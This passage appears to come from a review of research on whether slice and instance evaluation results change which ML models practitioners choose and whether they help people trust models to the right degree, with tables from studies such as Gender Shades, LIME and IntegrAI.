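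The researchers did not test this idea, and showing only counter-evidence could mislead people in the other direction. Suppose the model finds the giraffe in half of the feeding pictures, compared with 83% of all giraffe pictures. The weakness is real, but a set of 40 feeding pictures would contain about 20 successes, and a student who saw only those might abandon a correct hypothesis. A safer design would show a random sample of all matching pictures, with the successes and failures marked, beside the model's accuracy on other giraffe pictures. The student could then use the counter-evidence to refine the description, for example by noticing that the model fails only when a person's arm covers the giraffe's head.

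## Do slice and instance results change which model practitioners choose?

Someone who correctly identifies a model's weak slice may still deploy the model. Researchers have studied whether slice and instance results affect this decision by asking practitioners how they choose models and by watching people choose in experiments. There is also some evidence of what companies do in practice. The experiments give the most detail, but their participants didn't have to face the consequences of their choices.

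### Three toxicity classifiers, seen four ways

Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, asked 24 people with AI experience to imagine launching a social media platform and choose one of three classifiers to flag toxic comments. Model A had ordinary training. Model B had extra training to give the same label to sentences that differ only in an identity word, such as "gay" or "American". Model C had extra training to be accurate on comments about every group.

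Participants worked through four pages and chose a model after each one:

1. The first page showed overall accuracy, accuracy on toxic comments, accuracy on non-toxic comments, and the average of the last two, called balanced accuracy.
2. The second showed the same measures for slices of comments containing certain words, such as "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed".
3. The third showed paired edits, in the form of four sentences in which only the identity word changed.
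4. The last page let participants run ten more checks, using their own words and sentences or ready-made ones.

These are the shares who chose each model:

| After seeing | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall results | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Slices | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Paired edits | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Free exploration | 38% | 46% | 17% |

Support for model A fell from 21 people to seven over the first three pages, so at least 14 of the 24 changed their minds. On each of those pages, the most popular model was the one whose training matched what the page measured.

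### Did the views cause better choices?

All the participants saw the pages in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of the paired edits from the effect of seeing them third. There was also no comparison group that kept seeing only the overall results. People asked to choose again after every page may assume that the new information should matter. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that the measures people see affect which model they consider fair, but they describe the first three pages as a tutorial and leave order effects to a future experiment.

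Even if the pages did cause the changes, the new choices weren't clearly better. The models compared as follows:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Comments that keep the same label when the identity word changes | 49.7% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| Average difference in balanced accuracy between minority groups and all comments | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |

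Moving from A to B or C lowers balanced accuracy by 1.3 points but greatly improves consistency, which many people would consider a good trade. But B and C are almost equal on all three measures. After seeing the slice results, six times as many practitioners chose C as chose B, and after seeing four example sentences, 16 times as many chose B as chose C.

Four sentences are far too few to justify that preference. If each sentence were as likely to keep its label as an average comment, B would pass all four 29% of the time and C 27% of the time. Reliably detecting the difference in consistency between B and C would take thousands of comments.

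Paired edits can also favour a classifier that never flags anything, because its label never changes. One participant stayed with A because B "predicts everything as nontoxic" and most of the sentences seemed a little toxic. Another thought none of them were toxic and chose B as the most accurate. Including some clearly toxic sentences would have helped participants distinguish a consistent model from one that misses abuse.

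In the free exploration, at least five people abandoned B. Many participants had trouble inventing tests, and 54 of the 97 paired edits they customised kept a ready-made sentence and changed only the identity words. Participants rated the ready-made slices as the most helpful view and their own slices as the least helpful. The examples supplied with a tool may therefore influence which model users choose, even when they are free to write their own.

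### Opposite choices from the same slice

Participants also disagreed about which error is worse. After the first page, 17 of the 21 people who chose A wanted to catch as many toxic comments as possible. One wrote, "we would rather overpredict toxicity than underpredict". The only person to choose B at that stage thought it better to miss some toxic posts than to flag harmless ones.

People still disagreed about which model to choose after seeing the slice results. On comments mentioning Black or African American people, model A correctly classified 94.2% of the toxic comments but only 59.5% of the non-toxic ones. All ten people who chose A after the second page praised its ability to catch toxic comments about minorities. Seven of the 12 who chose C were more concerned about harmless comments being flagged.

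About a fifth of the comments containing these words in the training data were toxic. At that rate, for every 1,000 such comments, model A would miss about 12 toxic ones and wrongly flag about 324 harmless ones. If the platform deletes flagged comments, it will silence many people discussing race. If a moderator reads them first, the false flags will mainly take up the moderator's time. The scenario didn't specify what would happen to flagged comments, so participants had no basis for calculating an expected cost. Some said they were unsure how to weigh the two errors.

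### A choice with a right answer

An earlier experiment did have a right answer. In it, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two classifiers that judge whether a document is about Christianity or atheism. One learned from posts in online discussion groups. The other learned from the same posts after the researchers had removed many features that would not be useful elsewhere. They then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects:

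| Training data | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier, because the one that scored higher used words from the posts' headers as a shortcut. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts came from the same discussion groups, so the shortcut worked on them too.

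The participants were crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion. Each saw up to six documents, along with up to six words that explained each classifier's answer, and then said which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each.

In two versions, the explanations came from LIME, which makes copies of a document with random words removed and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. Copies closer to the original document count more in the fit. The other two versions used a cruder method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the classifier's answer changes.

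The versions also differed in how the documents were picked: two used random selection, and two used a program to choose a varied set. The program gives each word an importance, then repeatedly adds the document whose explanation contributes the most importance not yet covered. If "Posting", "Host" and "God" have importances of 3, 2 and 2, a document explained by "Posting" and "Host" adds 5, a second document with the same explanation adds nothing, and one explained by "God" adds 2, so the program would show the first and third documents.

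People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, and best with LIME explanations of varied documents. With either kind of explanation, they did much better on varied documents than on random ones. The choice of instances can therefore affect which model looks better when an evaluator has time to read only a few.

This is stronger evidence of better choices than the toxicity study, but it doesn't show that instances alone are enough, because every participant saw explanations along with the documents. The flaw was also easy to spot, since anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, whereas recognising that an X-ray classifier relies on chest drains takes medical knowledge. A practitioner would also normally know that the first classifier had scored 94%, and might trust that figure over six examples.

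Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated choices between models whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points on validation data but by at least five points on new data. A program stood in for the user and rejected any explanation that relied on misleading features the researchers had planted. It chose the better model more often with LIME than with the cruder method. The explanations therefore contained information that validation accuracy did not. However, the program recognised every planted feature it saw, which a person might not do.

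### When the highest average still wins

People can see a large performance gap and still prefer the model with the best overall score. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, describe a 2019 survey by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause. Its participants chose the fairest of three invented skin cancer models:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
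|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% |

They overwhelmingly preferred the first, although it has the widest gap between men and women. The choice is defensible, because the first model is seven points more accurate than the second for men and only one point less accurate for women. But it is a poor choice for clinics where more than 87.5% of the patients are women, because there the second model gets more cases right in total. Forde and colleagues make a similar argument about breast cancer, which is much more common in women. They add that you can't tell from these accuracies how many of the errors are missed cancers.

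Slice results have more influence when overall scores are close. Forde and colleagues trained the same chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the random order of the training images. For any one diagnosis, the AUCs of the 50 models differed by at most 0.023. But the gap between men and women in the share of ill patients detected varied by as much as 22.6 percentage points for a single diagnosis, so a hospital that chose by AUC would leave the size of that gap to chance.

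If the hospital chooses the model with the smallest gap, the winner's curse applies again, because some of the 50 models will have a small gap partly by chance. The hospital would need to measure the chosen model's gap again on held-out data before relying on it.

Additional measures can also divide people over which model to choose. Chen and Cummings (2023), in *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*, asked 33 people with machine-learning experience, most of them students, to choose models of hidden patterns in sequences of actions. The researchers had split the data into parts and reported which model had the best average result, which had the most consistent results, and which had the best result on its worst part.

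In one scenario, the same model was the most consistent and had the best worst case, and 31 of the 33 participants chose it. In the other two, each measure favoured a different model and the participants split. Some chose the simplest model for its simplicity, while others rejected it for that reason. Ten participants wanted more context, such as where the data came from or what the model was for. The scenarios compared results on random parts of the data rather than on slices with a shared property, but a team could easily face the same conflict between overall accuracy and accuracy on a slice. Agreeing on priorities before seeing the results would make the choice less arbitrary.

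### Tools for comparing models

In *Model LineUpper*, Narkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave 14 data scientists at an international technology company a tool for comparing 16 models that grade loan applications. The tool showed overall scores, the attributes each model relied on, and charts of the applications on which two models agreed or disagreed. Users could select a group of applications and see why each model graded them as it did. During the session, the researchers introduced new demands from imaginary colleagues. One wanted a model that people could interpret, another wanted the model's reasoning to make sense to loan officers, and a third wanted fewer loans to people likely to default.

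All 14 participants looked at which attributes mattered to each model overall, and most used them to break ties when they needed a model that loan officers would accept. Only a few looked at explanations for particular applications. Some said the task wasn't complex enough to need them. The overall scores may also have made these explanations seem unnecessary. In the researchers' illustration, one model is 92.3% accurate and the next best of the four shown is 75.5%, a gap so large that individual cases are unlikely to change the decision.

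The study describes how participants reasoned but doesn't report how many chose each model. Each new demand also gave them a reason to reconsider, so the study can't show what the instance view added. Their comments about their own jobs may be more useful. Most had compared models at work, and they said they often looked only at performance because writing code for a more detailed comparison takes too long. A faster tool might remove that obstacle, but the study did not follow participants back to work.

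Gleicher and colleagues give worked examples of using Boxer, the program that lets users combine slices by clicking on charts. In one, they compare three models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One model scores highest on every overall measure, but it tends to err by predicting "no" for white defendants and "yes" for African-American defendants, and it misses every African-American woman who did reoffend. In another example, two models identify poisonous mushrooms. One does better on every measure except recall, which probably matters most if people plan to eat the mushrooms.

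Either slice result could give a buyer good reason to reject the leading model, but these examples don't show how often practitioners look for such results or act on them.

### How organisations choose language models

Teams that build products on language models often choose the model after reading a few outputs. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025. Several used public leaderboards to narrow the options, but none evaluated their product with a full benchmark suite, which they considered nearly useless for this purpose. Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying out prompts and judging the answers by feel. One then generated more answers with different models and settings and asked users to rate them.

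A vibe check is an informal instance-based evaluation, so individual outputs seem to affect which model practitioners choose at work. But without a representative sample, practitioners can reject a good model over one memorable failure, or miss a common weakness because they saw a few impressive answers.

Finding failures doesn't always help a team choose a model, either. The interviews showed that teams could collect evidence of failures but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the model or the system that retrieves documents had caused them. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. Such a team doesn't know whether another model would do better, but it could find out by running the failed cases through a second model with everything else unchanged.

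*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), based on one team's experience, similarly recommends testing models inside the actual application and trying another model before rewording the instructions, since wording that helps in one deployment may do nothing or cause harm in another. The team set up its chatbot's document retrieval by experiment, changing one setting at a time, and chose the model last.

Public organisations have to consider more than accuracy. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including engineers, managers and policymakers. Even the technical staff struggled to relate a benchmark score to their own projects. They said seeing raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top-scoring model, even if another would work as well in practice and better reflect the city's other values.

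The researchers therefore built an overview of more than 30 models that rates factual accuracy and honesty from 1 to 5, shows cost and energy use, and reports bias separately for age, origin, disability and gender. No model was best on everything, so the choice still depends on which criteria matter most, and the city's experts and staff disagreed about that. Six of the seven advisory board members who answered a questionnaire gave inclusion the highest possible rating. Among 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, quality and factual accuracy came first by a wide margin, and inclusion scored much lower than it had with the board.

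The Amsterdam interviews are evidence of stated preferences. People who say a high score would tempt them may behave differently with a budget and a deadline. To learn whether the overview changes decisions, researchers would have to compare the models that similar projects choose with and without it.

Evidence from deployed systems is closer to the real decision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 17 of 20 teams with deployed agents used closed-source models. In a wider survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model. Some teams kept an old model running beside its replacement because the newer one broke existing workflows, so their decisions depended on how the new model handled particular tasks. However, these teams could have learned about the broken workflows from customer complaints rather than evaluations, so this is only indirect evidence that slice results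 influence choices.

Some organisations may soon use a rule to choose models. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a system that tests five models, from GLM-5.2 to the more expensive Opus 4.8, on every combination of programming task and difficulty. A model passes on a combination if it meets a minimum standard of quality and responds quickly enough. A company can then use different models for different slices of its work.

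The cheapest model per attempt isn't always the cheapest choice, because a failure may mean running the task again on a stronger model while a developer waits. Suppose a cheap model costs €0.10 per task and a strong one, which always succeeds, costs €0.30. If each failure also wastes €2 of a developer's time, trying the cheap model first costs

0.10 + (1 − p) × (0.30 + 2)

where p is its success rate. This is less than €0.30 only if p is above about 91%. Without the wasted time, the cheap model would need to succeed on just over a third of tasks. A rule like this makes the choice depend directly on the slice results, including any luck in them. A model that succeeds on 19 of 20 test tasks appears to pass easily, but the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 76% to 99%.

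### What companies did after a public audit

The companies named in *Gender Shades* made a different kind of decision, because they could replace the model they were selling. The auditors sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ in December 2017, then named them publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within seven months. Auditors repeated the test that August and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the difference in error rate between each system's worst and best group, in percentage points:

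| Company | Days until new version | Difference in May 2017 | Difference in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not in first audit | not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not in first audit | not measured | 22.5 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points at the three named companies. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, so it very probably influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence because nobody had tested those two in 2017. They may also have improved, or may have started from a worse position.

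The second audit used the same faces as the first. The companies had not received the images, but the published study described them in enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set, so some of the improvement may be specific to that kind of picture. The scoring rule also affects the error rate. IBM reported 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with the auditors' 17.0%, because IBM counted only answers in which its system was at least 99% confident.

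The auditors' slice results were only part of the pressure on these companies. The audit named several competitors at once and received national press coverage, so any company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. An internal report with the same figures might have had less effect. The results also don't show that customers changed supplier. A developer who moved to the latest version of Microsoft's service would have got a better model without comparing models.

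## Do the results lead people to trust a model to the right degree?

After a company chooses a model, someone still has to decide case by case whether to act on its output. A radiologist who knows that a model often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain can read those patients' scans with extra care and rely more on the model for others. Researchers have tested whether evaluation results help people make these decisions. Most of their participants were crowd workers, people without special training who do short online tasks for pay, so the findings may not apply to radiologists or engineers.

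### Stated trust, reliance and warranted trust

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a model when asked. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured it on a scale from 1 to 10.

Reliance is what people do with the model's advice. In the same experiments, each person made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. This gave two measures:

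- The agreement fraction is the share of all tasks on which the person's final answer matches the model's.
- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer.

Someone who initially disagrees with the model on eight of 20 tasks and switches to its answer on four of them has an agreement fraction of 80% and a switch fraction of 50%. Someone who initially disagrees on only four and never switches has the same agreement fraction but a switch fraction of 0%.

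Neither measure depends on whether the model was right. Warranted trust does, because it means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, call this appropriate trust. They call following a wrong recommendation overtrust and rejecting a right one undertrust. In their experiment the model was right on 20 of 27 cases. Three invented people show how the measures come apart:

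| Person | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Reliance | Warranted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 74% |
| B | 18 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 74% | 85% |
| C | 14 of 20 | 6 of 7 | 74% | 56% |

B and C rely on the model equally often, but B does better than the model alone and C does much worse.

This measure scores decisions by their outcomes, so it counts some sensible but unlucky decisions as errors of judgment. If a model is 95% accurate and people have no way to tell which cases it gets wrong, it is sensible to follow it every time, yet each case it gets wrong counts as overtrust. A fairer benchmark is the best result someone could get with the information they had.

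### What an overall accuracy figure does

Yin and colleagues ran three experiments with US crowd workers, who predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. In the first, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each, and all of them saw the same predictions from a model. The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. After 20 predictions, a screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

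Before that screen, people followed the model more often if they had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95%. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and only 1.4% after it. The trust people reported showed the same pattern. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference, though the stakes were too small to resemble those of a medical or financial decision.

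Even people who had read "95%" and then saw 80% came to rely on the model slightly more, as did every other group. The screen also showed them their own score, and only 3.4% of people had done as well as the model. In an exploratory analysis, the changes in reliance mostly fitted the idea that people compare the model's record with their own.

The second experiment, with 757 people, used models that got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 tasks right. After seeing 55% accuracy, people who had been told the model was 90% accurate no longer followed it significantly more than those who had been told 60%. That was reasonable, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would do that badly on 20 tasks less than once in 10,000 tries. In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw models with different accuracies in the first half of the tasks and identical predictions in the second half. The higher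 the accuracy they had seen, the more they followed the model, whatever accuracy the researchers had stated.

People therefore adjust their trust with experience, broadly in the right direction. But 20 cases are too few to estimate a model's accuracy precisely, and Yin and colleagues warn that an accurate model may lose people's trust if it performs poorly at first. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't help people decide which answers to follow, so someone who reads "95%" and follows the model more often will also follow more of its errors.

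### Telling people where the model fails

Slice results could help people trust a model to the right degree. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance improves how people use it, or for whom. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested the idea in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) with 225 crowd workers, who each did one of three tasks, judging whether hotel reviews were fake, sorting satellite images or naming birds. In each task, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw a model's answers, and a third also saw a warning whenever a case came from a slice where the model was weak. A typical warning gave the model's accuracy for "this type of instance".

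The researchers prepared the model's answers themselves to control the errors. Each person judged 30 cases. The model was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases from one weak slice and 1 of 5 from another. Among the reviews, the weak slices were very short ones and ones with more than three exclamation marks.

People who saw the model with the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the model. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the model with the warnings and people who saw it without them in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate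 benefit.

The best evidence for the warnings comes from a task in which people had to tell apart two kinds of woodpecker. People working alone did fairly well. People who saw only the model's answers did significantly worse because they followed its mistakes, and the warnings removed that harm.

The reviews show how hard such information can be to use. Each review had only two possible answers, so a warning that the model is 20% accurate means the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the model's answer in both weak slices and followed it everywhere else would have got 26 of 30 reviews right, or 87%. Always following the model would have given 73%, and every group averaged less than that. The warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy in either weak slice. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to overrule the model even when they knew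 it was probably wrong.

People were about 7 points more accurate on ordinary reviews, which carried no warning, when other reviews did carry warnings. Cabrera and colleagues think that linking the model's errors to known groups made it seem more dependable elsewhere, but the difference could be due to chance. The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the model, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

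### Teaching people when to use the model

A warning works only if software can recognise a weak slice as each case arrives. The alternative is to teach people to recognise it themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried this with 150 crowd workers who answered questions about short passages. The researchers simulated a model that was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others.

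One group of 50 people worked through nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, learned whether they and the model had been right, saw two contrasting examples and wrote down a rule for when to use the model. For each of 15 new questions, they then chose whether to answer it themselves or let the model answer, without seeing the model's answer first. A second group had no lessons but could see the model's answer before deciding. A third group had simpler lessons using LIME, the method that highlights influential words. The scores below are F1, which here measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one.

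| Group | All questions | Answered by the person | Answered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| All with full lessons | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Those who wrote correct rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Those who did not | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

The lessons made no difference overall. People who had them did better on the questions they answered themselves, but they also handed the model more questions that it got wrong. The comparison somewhat favors the other group, who could reject a model answer that looked silly.

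Only 25 of the 50 people wrote correct rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Those 25 scored nine points higher than the rest of their group, perhaps because they understood the model or because they were more careful to begin with. Even they often ignored their own rules. On the topics in the lessons, someone who applied the rules perfectly would have given the model only questions it could answer.

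In a second project, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had software write the rules (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). Their program, IntegrAI, looks for groups of cases where people use the model too much or too little, which are not always the model's weak slices. Suppose a model detects traffic lights with 85% accuracy by day and 70% at night, while a driver manages 90% and 60%. The driver should follow the model at night, when the model is less accurate than by day, because the driver is even less accurate. Someone who ranked the slices only by the model's accuracy would instead rely on it more by day, when the driver does better.

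A language model then describes each group. To refine each description, the program finds the case outside the group that fits the description best and the case inside the group that fits it worst. It then prompts the model to write a new description that excludes the first case and includes the second.

About 50 crowd workers per group used the descriptions to look for traffic lights in 20 blurred road pictures. The model alone was right on 79.0%.

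| What people had | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI Answer" |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.5% | |
| Model | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Model and IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Model and lessons from Domino's groups | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| Model and live recommendations | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| Model, IntegrAI lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% |

Only the IntegrAI lessons significantly improved on the model without lessons, by 5.4 points. This isn't good evidence that IntegrAI finds better groups than Domino, the slice discovery method. Results for the two sets of lessons differ by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, and the Domino lessons left out the step that describes the whole group. In the last row, people used the model's answer far more often than after lessons alone but were less accurate.

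Everyone in the study had also read a card listing the model's accuracy on several slices. People who had the card and the model but no lessons did no better than people without the model. One reason may be that people couldn't use some of the accuracy figures when deciding. The model was 62% accurate on pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% on pictures with none, but someone checking whether a picture contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies.

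The lessons had no effect in a second task, multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chat model. People got 52.8% right alone, 75.0% with the model, and 74.4% with both the model and lessons. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote in its one-sentence explanations that it couldn't answer, so people may already have known when to doubt it. Live recommendations without lessons added about six seconds per question and lowered accuracy to 69.8%, although that drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

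### Showing similar examples

Yang and colleagues studied 33 people who worked at a US national laboratory, rather than crowd workers. Sixteen of them had experience in data analysis or machine learning. Participants imagined being assistant botanists and decided whether to accept a classifier's name for a leaf. The classifier was 71% accurate. In most conditions, they also saw leaves from its training data, both of the species it had named and similar ones of other species. These examples appeared either as photographs or as charts of measurements such as elongation, in one of three layouts.

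Both kinds of examples increased warranted trust and reduced overtrust. The increase was large, at 0.84 standard deviations in one comparison. Photographs worked much better than charts. They also reduced undertrust, while charts had no clear effect on it. The layouts mattered less. With photographs, people found a simple grid more helpful than a branching diagram, but both produced about the same warranted trust. Experience with machine learning made no clear difference, but a sample of 33 is too small to rule one out.

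This is the most encouraging result for instance-level information, but it has three limitations. Most people can't name leaves unaided, so participants may have learned from the photographs what a hazel leaf looks like rather than when the classifier fails. They also found out after every decision whether the classifier had been right, which seldom happens so quickly at work. The examples came from the training data, so they showed what the classifier had learned from rather than how it had performed on a test.

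More detail can also make errors harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

### After a visible mistake

Reading individual errors could instead lead people to trust a good model too little. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and others (2002) and Dietvorst and others (2015) in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human predictions, a pattern called algorithm aversion. In work on a simulated factory line, users' trust settled at a level that matched the system's accuracy, but failures affected their trust more than successes did.

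A single error is weak evidence against a model. A model that is 90% accurate has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten cases. Showing people only a model's failures is therefore likely to make them trust it too little, unless they also learn how many cases it got right.

In the speed-dating experiments, people learned that the model had been wrong on four of 20 cases and still relied on it more. They saw totals rather than particular mistakes, and their own worse score beside the model's. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that people try a task themselves before using a model for it, so that they have a fair standard of comparison. Dietvorst and others later found that it also helps to let people make small adjustments to the algorithm's predictions.

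### From a few answers to other tasks

A language model can attempt almost anything, so users have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how lay people make this guess. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change it.

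They argue that a model's usefulness depends on which questions people give it:

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of uses that go to question x when people have model f, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance. In real use they depend on what people believe about the model, and those beliefs can be less accurate for a better model.

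Their example has two models that never fail at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and users soon learn to give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its users conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is right two-thirds of the time, less often than the first model, even though it can do more.

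Vafa and colleagues then predicted how people would use real models. When mistakes were minor, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because short interactions left people overconfident about them. How sure a person should be before using a model depends on how serious a mistake would be, as does the threshold for raising an alarm, so overconfidence does more harm when mistakes are serious.

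The last step was a prediction from the survey data, and nobody in the study handed real work to a model. GPT-4 is also far behind today's models, but the problem remains. Kelly and colleagues found that current models still get some questions wrong that people find easy, and most of those errors involve pictures. Teaching people may help, since it improved their predictions in the study by Stringham and colleagues.

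### Data scientists who trusted the tool

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists, rather than crowd workers, used two popular tools that chart how much each attribute contributes to a model's predictions. One was SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among attributes using Shapley values. The other displayed a GAM, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each attribute.

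Researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model of people's incomes. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 used to predict today's incomes | 10 |
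| Too few cases to suggest how to improve the model | 8 |
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| The same attribute included twice | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One employer listed under three names | 1 |

On average, participants noticed fewer than three of the six, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The charts gave participants enough information to doubt the model, but several used the charts to explain the oddities away.

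A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether the content of the charts mattered. The researchers showed about half of them charts altered to make the least important attributes appear the most important. These people were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, as they should have been. But they rated it just as ready for deployment as people who saw the true charts did, and few in either group expressed suspicion. Only 18.3% of all participants gave the model a low rating for deployment. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

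These tools explain predictions rather than search for slices, so the study doesn't show that people trust slice reports in the same way. But a ranked list of weak slices can look as authoritative as an explanation, and some of its entries may be there by chance. A team could easily adapt Kaur and colleagues' method by shuffling the accuracies among the slices in a report and checking whether the people who approve models notice anything wrong.
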